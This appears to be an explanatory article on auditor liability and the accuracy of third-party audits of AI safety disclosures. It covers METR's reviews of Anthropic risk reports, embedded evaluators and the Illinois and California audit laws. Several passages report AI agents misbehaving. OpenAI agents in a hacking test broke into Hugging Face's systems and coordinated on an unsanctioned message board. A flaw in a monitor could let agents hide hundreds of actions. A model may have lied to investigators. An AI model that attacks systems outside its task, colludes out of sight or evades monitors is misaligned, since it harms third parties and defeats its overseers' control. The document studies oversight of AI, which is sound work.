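# Auditor liability and the accuracy of third-party audits of AI safety disclosures

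## What does an auditor of an AI safety disclosure certify, and what can go wrong?

Auditor liability is an auditor's legal duty to pay for losses that follow from a wrong report. Investors have long sued accounting firms that approved false accounts, but the subject is new in artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable AI models publish AI safety disclosures, which describe the dangers of those models and what the companies have done to contain them. These disclosures include safety frameworks, which set out in advance which risks a company will test for and how it will respond; system cards, which describe a particular AI system and its test results; and risk reports, which give the company's case for how much danger remains. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) reported in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that twelve companies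 had published a safety framework by May 2025. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company keeps to what it has written, since most of the evidence is inside the company. An outside auditor could examine that evidence and report on it, but everyone else would then depend on the auditor having examined it properly.

### One disclosure and the people around it

Suppose that a developer called Tarn (an invented company) releases a model and publishes two sentences about it:

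> Before release, our model scored below the alarm threshold on all four biological-misuse tests in our safety framework. Our safeguards against biological misuse were in force at release.

The tests measure how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a low score is reassuring. The safeguards are mainly classifiers, filters that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

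Tarn hires an auditor to check the two sentences and pays its fee. The main international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial accounts is ISAE 3000; the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is one national edition. Every engagement under the standard has at least three parties: the party responsible for the matter under examination (Tarn), the auditor, and the intended users of the report. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) lists investors, customers and regulators as the people whose trust an audit is supposed to win, and an insurer deciding whether to cover Tarn belongs in the same group. These are the relying parties, and they normally pay the auditor nothing. The people who would fall ill if somebody used the model to make a pathogen have no contract with Tarn or the auditor, and most of them will never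 have heard of the report.

Under ISAE 3000, the developer, a legislature or the users themselves may hire the auditor. But when Tarn pays, the auditor's income comes from the party that most wants a favourable answer.

### Testing a model and vouching for a statement

An evaluator and an auditor may do much of the same work on Tarn's model, and one organisation may do both jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. It uses "audit" for a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, to provide assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

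An evaluator could run the four biological tests and publish only the four scores. It would be responsible for its own measurements, but not for anything Tarn wrote. An auditor checks Tarn's two sentences and reports whether they are right. Accountants also have an arrangement between the two, called agreed-upon procedures, in which the client and the firm agree on a list of steps, and the firm carries them out and reports what it found without drawing a conclusion. The difference matters for liability because a customer who has lost money can claim to have relied on an auditor's conclusion, but has to draw their own conclusion from a score.

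### Four things an auditor might vouch for

| What the auditor vouches for | Applied to Tarn | What could show the auditor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The released model scored below the threshold on four named tests, and the filters were running on the release date | A rerun of the tests; the filters' logs |
| A procedure | Tarn tested the final version of the model, as its framework promises, and the right executive signed off | Dated records; interviews with staff |
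| Compliance with a law | Tarn did what the statute requires of developers | The same records, plus a court's reading of the statute |
| An acceptable risk | The remaining danger of biological misuse is low enough to justify release | Possibly nothing |

Factual claims are the easiest to hold anyone to, if the developer states them precisely. "Passed" means little until the reader knows which version of the model Tarn tested, with which questions and against what threshold. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored developers' published reports against STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria for describing chemical and biological benchmark tests. Developers may leave out details to protect sensitive information, and in those cases the researchers counted a criterion as met if a third party had attested to it. That rule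 is probably sensible in biology, but it means readers have to take the third party's word on the details they cannot check.

"In force at release" leaves open where the filters were running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a real case, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in a risk report. Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges on them. If Tarn had the same gap, an auditor who pulled the logs of the public product would find the filters running and might sign. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which a finding is correct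 for the part that the auditor examined but misleading about the company as a whole. ISAE 3000 treats omissions as misstatements, so Tarn's second sentence could be materially wrong even though it is true of everything an ordinary customer uses.

A report on procedure covers only whether a company followed its own framework. Homewood and colleagues call this a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to contain the risk. A compliance report can be correct even when the model is dangerous, if the framework requires too little. It is easier to hold the auditor to such a report if the auditor first translated the framework into a list of specific controls and checked each one. Applying the framework's vague wording as written leaves much more room to argue afterwards about what "followed"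 meant.

How much judgment it takes to certify legal compliance depends on the statute. If a statute requires Tarn to publish a document by a certain date, the auditor has to check little more than when Tarn published it. But if it requires "reasonable" precautions, the auditor has to predict whether a court would find Tarn's precautions reasonable.

Vouching that a risk is acceptable is a different task, and outside reviewers who come close to it hedge heavily. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments about its model Claude Opus 4.6. The first concerned sabotage, meaning harm that the model's own misaligned actions might enable. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but called several of the supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident if the model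 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The second argument concerned catastrophic risk from the model automating research and development. Anthropic had also put this risk at very low, but METR (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion, which leaves open whether the risk is low or high.

An auditor could settle the factual claim in an afternoon with a filter log, but it is hard to see what later event would prove a judgment about risk wrong. Suppose Tarn's auditor vouches for a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in the coming year, when the true chance is one in fifty. The chance of a year without catastrophe is then 98%, against 99.9% if the auditor was right, so such a year would be very weak evidence for either figure. If the catastrophe does happen, the auditor can reply that one-in-a-thousand events sometimes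 happen.

The auditor also needs a clear definition of "acceptable." Under ISAE 3000, audit criteria must allow different auditors to reach reasonably consistent results, and vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. According to the standard's guidance, evidence may also be less objective when a statement concerns the future. Homewood and colleagues point out that some companies define acceptable risk relative to what their competitors have deployed, so the auditor's benchmark changes as competitors deploy new models. Tarn's auditor could instead vouch only that the evidence Tarn cites exists and that Tarn reports it correctly. That would be much easier to enforce, but it would not answer the hospital's question about whether the model it was thinking of buying was safe.

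### How sure the auditor claims to be

Auditors call the level of confidence they attach to a conclusion "assurance". Under ISAE 3000, an auditor gives *reasonable assurance* when it has reduced the chance of wrongly approving a materially false statement to an acceptably low level. "Material" means, roughly, serious enough to affect what a relying party decides. The auditor gives *limited assurance* when that chance is higher but the work still adds meaningfully to readers' confidence. A sample conclusion with reasonable assurance is "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." With limited assurance, the auditor instead writes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material breach of that law.

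The work behind the two sentences differs a good deal. For limited assurance on Tarn's disclosure, the auditor might interview the safety staff, read the test summaries and ask about any score that looked odd beside those of earlier models. For reasonable assurance it would probably rerun tests on the released version, inspect the filters' logs across all of Tarn's platforms and seek confirmation from outside the company. Neither level carries a percentage, and even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, since auditors work from samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. (For AI audits in particular, Brundage and colleagues have proposed a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.)

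The standard's term for the chance of wrongly approving a false statement is engagement risk. Suppose one disclosure in ten like Tarn's starts out materially wrong, the developer's internal checks miss half of those errors, and the auditor misses a fifth of the errors that remain. Then one disclosure in a hundred ends up both wrong and approved (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2). The auditor directly controls only the last of these three rates. The definition expressly excludes the auditor's own losses from lawsuits or bad publicity, so on paper an auditor owes the same care whether or not anyone could sue it, but whether auditors behave that way is an empirical question.

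### Two errors, and two reasons for the worse one

A clean report finds no material error or breach. If Tarn's disclosure is materially untrue, a clean report on it is a *false clean report*, which harms the relying parties and anyone the model helps to injure. If the disclosure is true and the auditor reports against it, the auditor has raised a *false alarm*. Tarn then needlessly loses sales or delays a release, and customers go without a model that was fine. An auditor with doubts can instead approve the disclosure "except for" some named matter, decline to give a conclusion, or resign.

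An auditor can wrongly pass fewer models by wrongly failing more. Suppose a model should fail a test if its true average is above 20 per cent correct answers, and that repeated runs on the same model are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 3 points. A model with a true average of 22 should fail, but a single rerun will score below 20 about a quarter of the time, and the auditor will pass it. A model with a true average of 18 should pass, but a single rerun will wrongly fail it equally often. A nervous auditor might refuse to sign unless the rerun scored below 17. That would reduce the chance of passing the bad model to about 5 per cent, but raise the chance of failing the good one to about 63 per cent. If the auditor instead kept the threshold at 20 and averaged nine reruns, both error rates would drop to about 2 per cent. Both changes make the auditor less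 likely to sign for a bad model, but only the extra reruns make its reports more accurate.

False clean reports have two quite different causes. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, quote the definition that the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo gave in 1981, in which audit quality is the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. As a formula:

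P(reports the fault) = P(finds it) × P(reports it, having found it)

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose Tarn's disclosure is wrong, and the auditor has an 80 per cent chance of finding the fault and a 75 per cent chance of reporting it once found. Tarn then gets an honest adverse report in only 60 per cent of cases. The auditor misses the fault in 20 per cent of cases and finds it but stays silent in the other 20 per cent. Better tools and longer hours would help only with finding faults. An auditor that skimps on the work saves money on staff and computing, whereas one that stays silent has already spent that money and is protecting its relationship with Tarn.

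Silence and skimping also leave different traces. ISAE 3000 requires an auditor that comes across information inconsistent with its final conclusion on a significant matter to document how it dealt with the inconsistency. An auditor that stays silent about a problem may therefore leave a record of it for a court to find, at least if it kept honest files, whereas an auditor that skimps leaves a gap in the files. Even a careful and honest auditor would miss some faults, for example because Tarn forged the logs well.

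### What an error can cost the auditor

Which of these auditors has to pay depends on the legal rule.

An auditor is liable for *negligence* only if it took less care than the law requires and the lack of care led to the loss. Tarn's auditor would probably be negligent if it signed without opening filter logs that any competent auditor would have opened.

*Strict liability* makes an auditor liable for a wrong report no matter how carefully it worked, so even the auditor whom Tarn deceived with expertly forged logs would owe damages.

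*Fraud* broadly means making a false statement, knowing it is false or not caring whether it is true, and intending others to rely on it. An auditor that found the filters switched off and signed anyway would clearly be committing fraud.

An auditor can lose more than damages. A government or professional body can fine it or take away its licence, and Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body for AI auditors with the power to revoke accreditation. In American finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets, brings its own enforcement cases, and Rajgopal and colleagues collected allegations against auditors from those cases and from investors' lawsuits. An auditor with professional liability insurance passes part of a claim to its insurer, but it may then face a higher premium or be unable to renew the policy. An auditor can also lose its reputation.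 Rothenberg, writing about financial auditors, notes that legal liability is virtually nonexistent in some countries outside the United States, and that researchers have suggested that auditors who face no damages do good audits mainly to protect their reputations.

How much the public benefits from the auditor's honesty depends on whether Tarn needs the auditor's approval. A *gatekeeper* is a private party that can block a firm's misconduct by withholding approval the firm needs. Tarn's auditor is a gatekeeper if a statute, a large customer or an insurer requires a clean report before the model is released. Much of today's outside review of AI developers carries no such power. Among the responses to a finding of noncompliance that Homewood and colleagues consider, the weakest involves no delay. A review may also not take place. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a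 commentary on the company's August 2026 report, that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of that report but had not done so.

Auditors also face most of the penalties for a false clean report only if somebody discovers the error. That may take years, and if the error is in a judgment about acceptable risk, it may never happen. An auditor that gives an honest adverse report can be penalized much sooner, because Tarn can choose a different auditor for its next model.

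## Who audits AI developers' safety claims now, and on what terms?

As of late 2026, the leading AI developers use a few small organisations for outside checks, which still take place at the developers' invitation. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (CNBC, 2026) names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among these organisations and notes that most such groups are nonprofits. What they may see and publish varies considerably between arrangements.

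### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are probably the closest thing to an audit of an AI safety disclosure. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the argument, along with other material. Seeing both drafts allows a reviewer to tell readers whether the redactions hid anything important.

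In a review of this kind, METR looks for weak points in the developer's argument rather than building its own estimate of the risk from scratch. A reviewer working this way on Tarn, the invented developer, would check whether the four biological tests support Tarn's conclusion, but would not necessarily rerun them.

METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February 2026 and a revision it received on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March draft, found that the evidence was generally represented clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places. When METR published the review on 12 March, Anthropic had not yet updated the public report, so readers that week saw a slightly different version from the one the review covers. METR expected the public text to match the March draft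 "in content, though not necessarily in exact wording", and promised a further review if any change affected its opinions.

METR followed the same procedure in May for Anthropic's argument about automated research and development, which it found inadequately supported. For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers could also draw on non-public information from an earlier review, which a new reviewer would have had to request.

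Anthropic has not bound itself to any of this. Its policy only commits it to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Its second risk report, published in mid-August 2026, was 186 pages long. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it covered four kinds of threat and raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

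METR published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October and one of the automated-research section on 5 November. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. A customer who had to decide in August or September had to do so before either review was published. METR's list of publications shows no review of the chemical and biological section, in which Anthropic disclosed that its filters had not covered its contractors' traffic.

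### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. In August they published a joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also posted. METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy, but the researchers used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

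OpenAI set the dates that the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about how the agents behaved. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the planned repairs. They worked as evaluators, not auditors, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report on the incident. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described third-party assessments as a way to confirm its safety claims or add evidence for them, but this investigation could not confirm OpenAI's account of the incident.

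What the researchers could learn depended on what OpenAI gave them. At first they had two days on OpenAI's premises and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected to capture the agents that had used the message board. The researchers "significantly" expanded and revised their report as a result. If OpenAI had stopped after the first visit, they would have published a less accurate report even though they had worked just as carefully.

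Even then, they could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents. METR had proposed a much higher standard a few weeks earlier. The Decoder reported that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires being able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for its causes.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Some of those agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time; one left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The researchers wrote that they could not rule out that the model had lied to them. They thought a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they did not have time to read everything by hand.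 It is hard to say whether a court would find that they had taken reasonable care.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The researchers had quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than a hundred times in a private report to OpenAI, which limited them to thirty such quotations in public. The researchers also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on drafts. The public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI cut nothing important to the conclusions. METR had included a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

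The Hugging Face report admits in an unusually frank footnote that its authors knew their conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. The report stands by its substantive claims. METR faced this pressure even though it was paid no fees. In DeAngelo's terms, the pressure affects the chance that an auditor reports what it has found.

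### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised on 12 September to do the same. Both companies have since made arrangements, but on quite different terms.

OpenAI had tried something similar before the pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The researchers could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI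 told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with the firm's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

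Under a different arrangement, Anthropic gives six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

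These terms belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. UA.News reports that METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier, so it is unclear which tier Accenture belongs to.

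Anthropic kept broader rights over an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which METR staff carried out there from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's report, reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, says Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. It would also be hard for anyone to show that METR had been careless, because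 much of the evidence is available only inside Anthropic.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table shows the first phase, as Mowshowitz describes it in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
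| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

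Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule lets OpenAI keep an awkward remark out of print, but it also matters for liability. If OpenAI attested to something false, Apollo would have a good argument that the error was OpenAI's.

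Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives the evaluators no access to its Slack messages and limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the kind of check that a compliance review of Tarn would make.

Staff may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and CNBC reports that two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. If Balesni is right that staff are afraid, evaluators at OpenAI will find less, however hard they work.

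### The White House Accord and ISO certificates

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The Associated Press reports that the accord also covers a board committee.

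Because the pledge says "or", a company that hired an evaluator to run some tests and publish the scores could claim to have kept its promise, even if nobody had vouched for the company's own statements. A customer might not learn much from the scores either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings in which the testers tried the model. OpenAI has already presented its November agreements as fulfilling the Accord.

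Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 is a more conventional kind of audit. The standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, division of responsibilities and risk assessment procedures. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body to check its management system against those requirements. Tarn's customers could learn from such a certificate that Tarn has a procedure for testing models before release, but not that this model had scored below the alarm threshold or that the biological filters had been running on every platform.

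### What a full audit would require

Brundage and colleagues published their proposal for "frontier AI auditing" in January 2026, before most of these arrangements existed. They define it as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts require deep, secure access to non-public information. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much an auditor has to take on trust:

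| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and speaks mainly about a particular system | The peak of existing practice; recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risk across the company | Recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
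| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines more of the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Only an auditor working at AAL-4 would claim it could rule out deception such as Tarn forging its filter logs. An auditor that plainly states it worked at AAL-1 has told readers that it took much of the company's information on trust, so they would presumably find it harder to complain later that it missed a forgery. METR's new position at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, since METR's researchers can examine the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's four projects are narrower, although the evaluators get deep access to particular things, such as training records.

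Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments relied on publicly available information and products. Developers that gave outsiders more access usually did so under bespoke contracts whose terms were rarely public, and the developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers could not always tell whether a bad result had been softened or withheld. METR's redaction statements partly address that problem, but they don't address developers' influence over scope.

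The proposal would also attach conditions to each finding, so that the finding lapses when an important assumption stops being true. This is sensible for models that change every few weeks, and it would help settle what the auditor was responsible for. If Tarn switched off its filters a month after the audit, the auditor's conclusion would expire, but that wouldn't mean it was wrong when the auditor made it.

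Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" from liability to protect good-faith safety research and auditing. An auditor would keep the protection only if it followed established best practices, and they want to avoid leaving a liability gap. This would resemble a negligence rule with best practice as the standard of care, but in a field this young there may be little agreement on what best practice is. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which such a safe harbor might protect, although not every contributor endorses every claim in the paper.

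According to the paper, audits should also help companies that adopt AI show in court that they took reasonable care. If courts accept that defence, an audit report that wrongly clears a dangerous model could encourage a hospital to use it, and then help the hospital defend itself against a patient injured as a result.

### What each auditor stands to lose

METR has no fee to lose if one of its reviews proves wrong. It would lose some of its reputation, and perhaps some donors. That would matter because METR depends on donations, and it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But donors and developers may well want different things from METR, which also needs developers to keep giving it access. A harsh report could put that access at risk even if it is accurate.

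Anthropic pays Accenture and has other business with it, so Accenture could lose a good deal by displeasing Anthropic. Accenture is also a large public company, with enough assets to be worth suing and a reputation that matters to its other clients. Apollo and Transluce would mainly risk their reputations and future access. Transluce already has a follow-on assessment planned with OpenAI for early 2027. Goodfire's position is more commercial. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A body that issues ISO certificates can lose its accreditation for poor work, which would make its certificates much less valuable.

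The White House Accord adds little to these losses, since it is voluntary even for developers. The access, publication and redaction terms described above also don't settle who would compensate a customer or investor who relied on a wrong report. A contract could cap the evaluator's liability to the developer, or require the developer to cover other people's claims against the evaluator. Without seeing the contract, an outsider cannot tell whether an evaluator has any money at stake.

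## What do AI laws do to an auditor who is wrong?

The American AI laws passed so far mostly don't settle who pays for a wrong report when the contract leaves that open. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 but penalises only developers, and California will be able to remove a bad auditor from a register. A bill in Congress would license auditors and shield them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. In the European Union, authorities can fine some AI auditors, but not those that examine the most capable models.

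### Illinois penalises the developer

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). Latham & Watkins described it as the first American law to require third-party audits for large AI developers (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). California and New York have similar laws, but neither requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

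The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a "large frontier developer" to have an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

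The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor needs no licence, but it must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of these models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, could audit Anthropic.

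Illinois's AI safety law limits the audit to the requirements of section 10. Under that section, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to examine them. Some summaries suggest a broader audit, such as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), which describes an audit of compliance with "the Act's obligations".

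Because the ban on false statements is in section 10, an auditor would have to consider whether Tarn's two sentences about biological misuse were true. But the ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose Tarn's managers honestly and reasonably believed that the filters covered every platform, but contractors were using the model without them. Tarn's disclosure would be untrue but would not break the ban, so an auditor could correctly report that Tarn had complied. A hospital would be wrong to read that clean report as confirmation that the filters had been running everywhere.

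The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, with the reasons for them. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior people are in charge and have enough power. The auditor must list its audit staff, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

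The Act does not specify how much assurance that signature gives. It refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and auditors have barely begun to develop such standards for AI. An auditor might therefore offer only limited assurance and argue that it had complied.

A developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if it makes a prohibited false statement, skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Even $3 million is less than 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that must be audited. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the Act gives private parties no new right to sue over violations.

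None of these penalties applies to auditors. The ban on false statements covers only developers, so an auditor that found Tarn's filters switched off and signed anyway would not break it. The auditor would presumably break the duty to follow auditing standards, but the Act sets no penalty for that.

A developer may have to pay for some of its auditor's failings. If Tarn's auditor secretly owned shares in Tarn, or left its conflicts of interest out of the report, the attorney general could argue that Tarn had not obtained the independent audit the law requires or had not published a compliant report. Tarn could then try to recover any penalty from the auditor under their contract. The attorney general would find it harder to make this argument about a report that has all the required contents but reaches the wrong conclusion.

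A false clean report could also protect the developer. If Tarn's managers did not know about the gap in the filters and repeated the auditor's conclusion on their website, they could cite the audit as evidence that their statement was reasonable. If a court agreed, neither Tarn nor its auditor would owe the state anything.

It may also be hard to find out afterwards what the auditor did. The developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and can require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. The developer must keep the unredacted report while it has a frontier model deployed and for five years afterwards, but the Act does not require the auditor to keep its working papers. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy, so an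 official looking for a careless audit would start with a document the developer had redacted.

The Illinois General Assembly left all existing rights and remedies in place, so whether an auditor owes damages in Illinois depends on ordinary lawsuits. The published report, signed by a lead auditor, might be useful evidence in those lawsuits.

### California can remove an auditor from its register

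California nearly required audits a year before Illinois did. SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier developers, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. One draft would also have made them hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols, but legislators dropped that clause before passing the law. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 July 2026, lists other AI bills that lost their audit clauses before they passed.

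The committee offered a possible explanation from a letter by the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups. The groups wanted auditors to face "reputational and legal consequences for their misconduct, negligence, if not ethical violations", and they called the existing AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". Developers have a reason to want accountable auditors, since they have to hand over trade secrets and want courts to trust the reports. It is still slightly odd that the groups wrote this in opposition to AB 1405, a bill to regulate AI auditors.

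California's AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the final text and earlier drafts. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

The law does not require any developer to have such an audit. It probably applies to an auditor that checks whether a developer follows the framework SB 53 requires, but probably not to METR's reviews of whether Anthropic's arguments about risk are sound, unless METR also reports on legal compliance.

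A registered auditor must give the client a report that sets out:

- the scope, objectives and results of the audit, with the documentation behind the results;
- measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the client has followed its internal safety standards, so far as the audit covers them;
- anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access.

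The California auditor also signs a statement that it conducted the audit according to the law, whereas the Illinois auditor certifies the results. If Tarn deceived its auditor with forged logs even though the auditor followed every rule, the California statement would still be true but the Illinois certificate would be wrong.

The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not examine a system or control that it materially designed or operated. People working on the audit may not look for a job with the client during the audit, and the auditor may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law does not, so Tarn could hire the lead auditor the day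 after the audit ends.

Auditors must keep what they gave the client, and the documents that support their results, for at least ten years. These records could be important evidence in a later dispute over whether an auditor skimped on the work or withheld findings.

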